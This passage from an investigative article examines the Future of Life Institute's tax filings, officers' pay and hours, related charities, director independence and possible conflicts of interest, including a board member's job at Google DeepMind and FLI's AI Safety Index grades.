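| 2017 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0 | Treasurer, unpaid | Secretary, unpaid |
| 2018 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0 | Treasurer, unpaid | Secretary, unpaid |
| 2019 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0 | Treasurer, unpaid | Secretary, unpaid |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Treasurer, unpaid | Not listed |
| 2021 | 549.5 | 16.1 | 0.2 | Treasurer, unpaid | Director, unpaid |
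| 2022 | −85.6 | 379.0 | 2.1 | Treasurer, $91,827 | Director, unpaid |
| 2023 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 2.6 | Secretary, $27,077 | Director, unpaid |
| 2024 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 2.8 | Secretary, unpaid | Director, unpaid |

The 2015 spending is lower than the $2.9 million in FLI's annual report, probably because some grants never passed through FLI's own accounts. In that report, FLI thanked the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing a separate fund that had made its grants possible.

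In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a very large gift to FLI. FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions that year. It lost $123.6 million selling assets in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022. Such losses count against revenue on Form 990, which is why the revenue figure for 2022 is negative.

FLI also paid its first salaries in 2021. Jared Brown, its director of US and international policy, received $124,136, and Aguirre received $62,118. By 2024 FLI had 29 employees. In July 2026 its *Our people* page listed 38 staff, including Aguirre as president and chief executive and Richard Mallah, who had been a volunteer in 2015. The page listed Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark only as board members.

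Krakovna's title changed before the money arrived. Aguirre was secretary by 2020, and Krakovna, who is missing from that year's summary, was listed as an ordinary director in 2021. She probably stayed on the board in between, because the 2020 summary most likely left out directors who held no office. It includes only the president, treasurer and secretary, and it also omits Tallinn, who FLI says has served continuously.

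Krakovna's title is a poor guide to her work. She was secretary when she coordinated the volunteers in Boston and still secretary in 2019, at least two years after joining DeepMind in London.

### How much time did they give?

In 2024 Krakovna worked an average of one hour a week for FLI and Chita-Tegmark five, according to the copy of FLI's tax return on Civic Intelligence, which republishes nonprofits' filings. Tallinn also worked one hour, Tegmark 16 and Aguirre 38. An hour a week is enough to read board papers and attend meetings, but not to run a programme.

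These figures are estimates, probably rough ones. According to Civic Intelligence's *Max Tegmark* page, FLI reported ten hours a week for Max Tegmark every year from 2014 to 2018, although it held major conferences in only some of those years. His reported hours rose to 33 in 2022 and 2023. Krakovna's and Chita-Tegmark's hours at FLI before 2024 are harder to establish, so the returns can't show how much time Krakovna spent on the volunteers.

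The Lightcone Foundation, a related charity, reported that in 2022 Chita-Tegmark worked one hour a week for it and 39 for related organisations, according to Civic Intelligence. It gave the same figures for Tegmark and Aguirre, so the 39 hours may have been entered just to bring each person's total to 40. Even so, the figures suggest that she did much more in 2022 than in 2024.

### Chita-Tegmark as treasurer of three charities

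Two related charities, the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation, were set up in 2022. Chita-Tegmark was treasurer of both, as well as of FLI. Each had a four-member board consisting of all of FLI's founders except Krakovna.

Lightcone exists mainly to make grants. It received $162.6 million from related organisations in its first year, almost certainly from FLI, whose spending jumped to $379 million that year. In 2025, Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million, about 99% of FLI's revenue, according to FLI's audited accounts.

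The Future of Life Foundation started with $25 million and spent nothing in 2022. Chita-Tegmark was its unpaid treasurer, with zero reported hours, according to its return at Civic Intelligence. Both charities named her as the person who kept their books.

FLI's return shows that it paid Chita-Tegmark $91,827 in 2022 but doesn't describe the work. The work was probably financial, since she was treasurer of three charities while they were moving very large sums. Lightcone's return lists the same amount as pay from a related organisation, so it was not a second salary.

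Her pay fell as she gave up the treasurer's job at FLI. The 2023 return lists Aguirre as treasurer and her as secretary. She received $27,077 that year, about three and a half months' pay at her 2022 rate. A handover in the spring of 2023 would explain that amount, but this is a guess.

It is not certain that she remained unpaid in 2025. FLI's accounts for that year show $333,185 in consulting fees to one board member and $470,826 in payroll costs for another, without naming either. The second board member was almost certainly Aguirre, who earned about that much in 2024. Tegmark is the most likely recipient of the consulting fees, because he had earned more than $400,000 a year from FLI or a related organisation, far more than either woman ever had.

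### What do a director and a board secretary do?

A nonprofit's directors are legally responsible for it. They appoint and oversee the chief executive, approve major decisions and must put the organisation's interests before their own. They usually leave daily work to the staff. A treasurer oversees the finances. A secretary is responsible for the minutes and other official records, and has the same vote as any other director.

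FLI said in an earlier version of its finances page, with figures for 2024, that its board and internal teams decided its policy positions. By November 2026, the newer version said that the teams developed the positions and the board made sure they fitted FLI's mission. The board has a smaller role in the newer wording, though FLI may only have described the same arrangement more carefully.

In July the board's five members were Tegmark (the chair), Aguirre, Tallinn, Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark, who was still secretary. The board still had five members that November, with no sign that anyone had left.

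Form 990 reports directors' hours but reveals little about their influence. A director who spends five hours a week on paperwork may have less influence than one who works a single hour but casts a deciding vote or persuades a colleague. The returns don't show how anyone voted, who proposed a policy or whose advice Tegmark and Aguirre followed.

### A married couple on a board of five

US tax rules allow married couples to serve on a charity's board, but the charity must disclose and explain any family relationship among its directors or officers on Form 990. For 2024, FLI wrote that its "board president and treasurer have a family relationship". In 2022, the Future of Life Foundation stated that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark were married.

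FLI's explanation mistakenly calls Chita-Tegmark treasurer, a position she no longer held. FLI probably copied the sentence from an earlier return. The 2024 return also lists both her and Aguirre as secretary, and lists no treasurer. Aguirre had been treasurer the year before, so his new title may be a mistake.

Chita-Tegmark and her husband, Max Tegmark, hold 40% of the votes on FLI's board and need one more director to form a majority. In 2022 they held two of the four seats at each of the two related charities, enough to block any decision that needed a majority. They may disagree with each other, and nothing suggests that they voted as a bloc.

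FLI also reported on the form that two of its five directors were independent in 2024. A director is generally not independent if the charity or a related organisation employs them or pays them more than $10,000 for other work, or if they or their relatives have certain financial dealings with it. Aguirre was an employee, and a related organisation paid Tegmark $457,840. Chita-Tegmark was unpaid but married to Tegmark, so the two independent directors were most likely Tallinn and Krakovna.

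This would give Krakovna more power than one would expect from her one hour of work a week. FLI reported that a subcommittee of independent directors set pay in 2024, guided by salaries at similar nonprofits and people's previous earnings. If only she and Tallinn were independent, one or both of them decided what FLI's leaders earned.

The same four people sat on the boards of Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation, but for 2022 Lightcone reported one independent director and the Foundation reported four. Lightcone's count looks right and the Foundation's looks like a mistake, because FLI was related to both charities and had paid three of the four directors.

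FLI's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which the board adopted on 24 February 2024, requires directors to tell the board about any potential conflict, including one that involves a close relative. The director may give their view but must leave the meeting while the others discuss and vote on whether a conflict exists. If the others find one, the director may provide information but must leave again before the final discussion and vote on the transaction.

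The policy bars anyone who receives a substantial part of their income from FLI, "directly or indirectly", from taking part in decisions about leaders' pay. This should keep Chita-Tegmark and her husband out of decisions about each other's pay from FLI. The policy also makes the secretary responsible for keeping minutes of how the board handles conflicts, though she may delegate this. Chita-Tegmark may therefore be responsible for the record of cases that involve her own family, and it would be sensible for someone else to keep it.

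FLI reported identifying no conflicts of interest in 2024. In its summary of FLI's 2022 return, ProPublica marks the return as reporting "conflict of interest transactions" but gives no details. Charities must report many lawful dealings with insiders, including some payments to directors' relatives, so the mark is not a finding of wrongdoing. It may reflect FLI's payments to both spouses that year.

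### Krakovna's job at DeepMind

Krakovna helps to govern FLI, which publicly assesses her employer, Google DeepMind. In 2024 FLI launched the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. For the first edition, FLI convened a panel of independent experts to assess DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and DeepMind received a D+.

FLI wanted the index to make AI companies more accountable and planned to update it regularly. The panel found that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, had no adequate strategy for keeping it safe and under human control. It also thought that profit pressure led companies to cut corners, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

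The possible conflict goes beyond the grades, because in 2024 FLI also campaigned for SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The governor vetoed the bill, but it could have cost Google money, and Krakovna was a director of one of the groups campaigning for it.

Krakovna's roles at DeepMind and FLI could conflict. She might want FLI to go easy on DeepMind, where she earns her living and has colleagues she respects. She might also find it hard to serve DeepMind's interests while helping to direct a campaign against much of what it does, or to keep its confidential plans out of her advice to FLI. But a board that oversees work on AI safety benefits from having a member who does the research. FLI may value her for that reason, though it gives no explanation on its finances page.

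FLI's conflict-of-interest policy probably covers Krakovna's job at DeepMind. It defines a potential conflict as any professional interest that might influence a director's judgement, or appear to, and her job seems to meet that definition whenever the board discusses DeepMind. But the policy's detailed procedure is mainly about transactions, such as a contract with a director's employer, and a bad grade for DeepMind is not a transaction.

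Krakovna's board profile on FLI's website describes her as a research scientist in AI safety at DeepMind. FLI has not said whether she takes part in board decisions about the company. She may have disclosed the matter and left the room, the board may have decided that there was no conflict, or nobody may have raised it. The statement that FLI found no conflicts in 2024 makes the first possibility less likely for that year, since a director normally leaves only while the board is deciding whether a conflict exists, or for the final vote once it has found one.

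According to its finances page, FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI. FLI also explains there that Tallinn, who has donated to it, takes part in decisions under the same conflict rules as the other directors. The page has no similar explanation for a director whose salary comes from a company whose donations FLI refuses.

There is no evidence that Krakovna has softened FLI's position. The panel graded DeepMind, and the D+ it gave is too low to look like favouritism. But FLI chose the panel, so the board could in principle have influenced the index without changing any grades.

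Her public views also count against the suspicion. She signed the March 2023 open letter in which FLI called for a pause that would have applied to her own laboratory, DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders did not sign it. Two months later she signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That took less independence, because DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed it.

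Krakovna says on LessWrong that her views do not represent DeepMind or FLI. This disclaimer applies to her posts and has no bearing on how she votes as a director. It is unclear whether Chita-Tegmark signed either document, or whether either woman signed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

FLI could resolve most of the doubt about Krakovna's position by stating on its finances page whether she takes part in board discussions about DeepMind or laws that would affect it.
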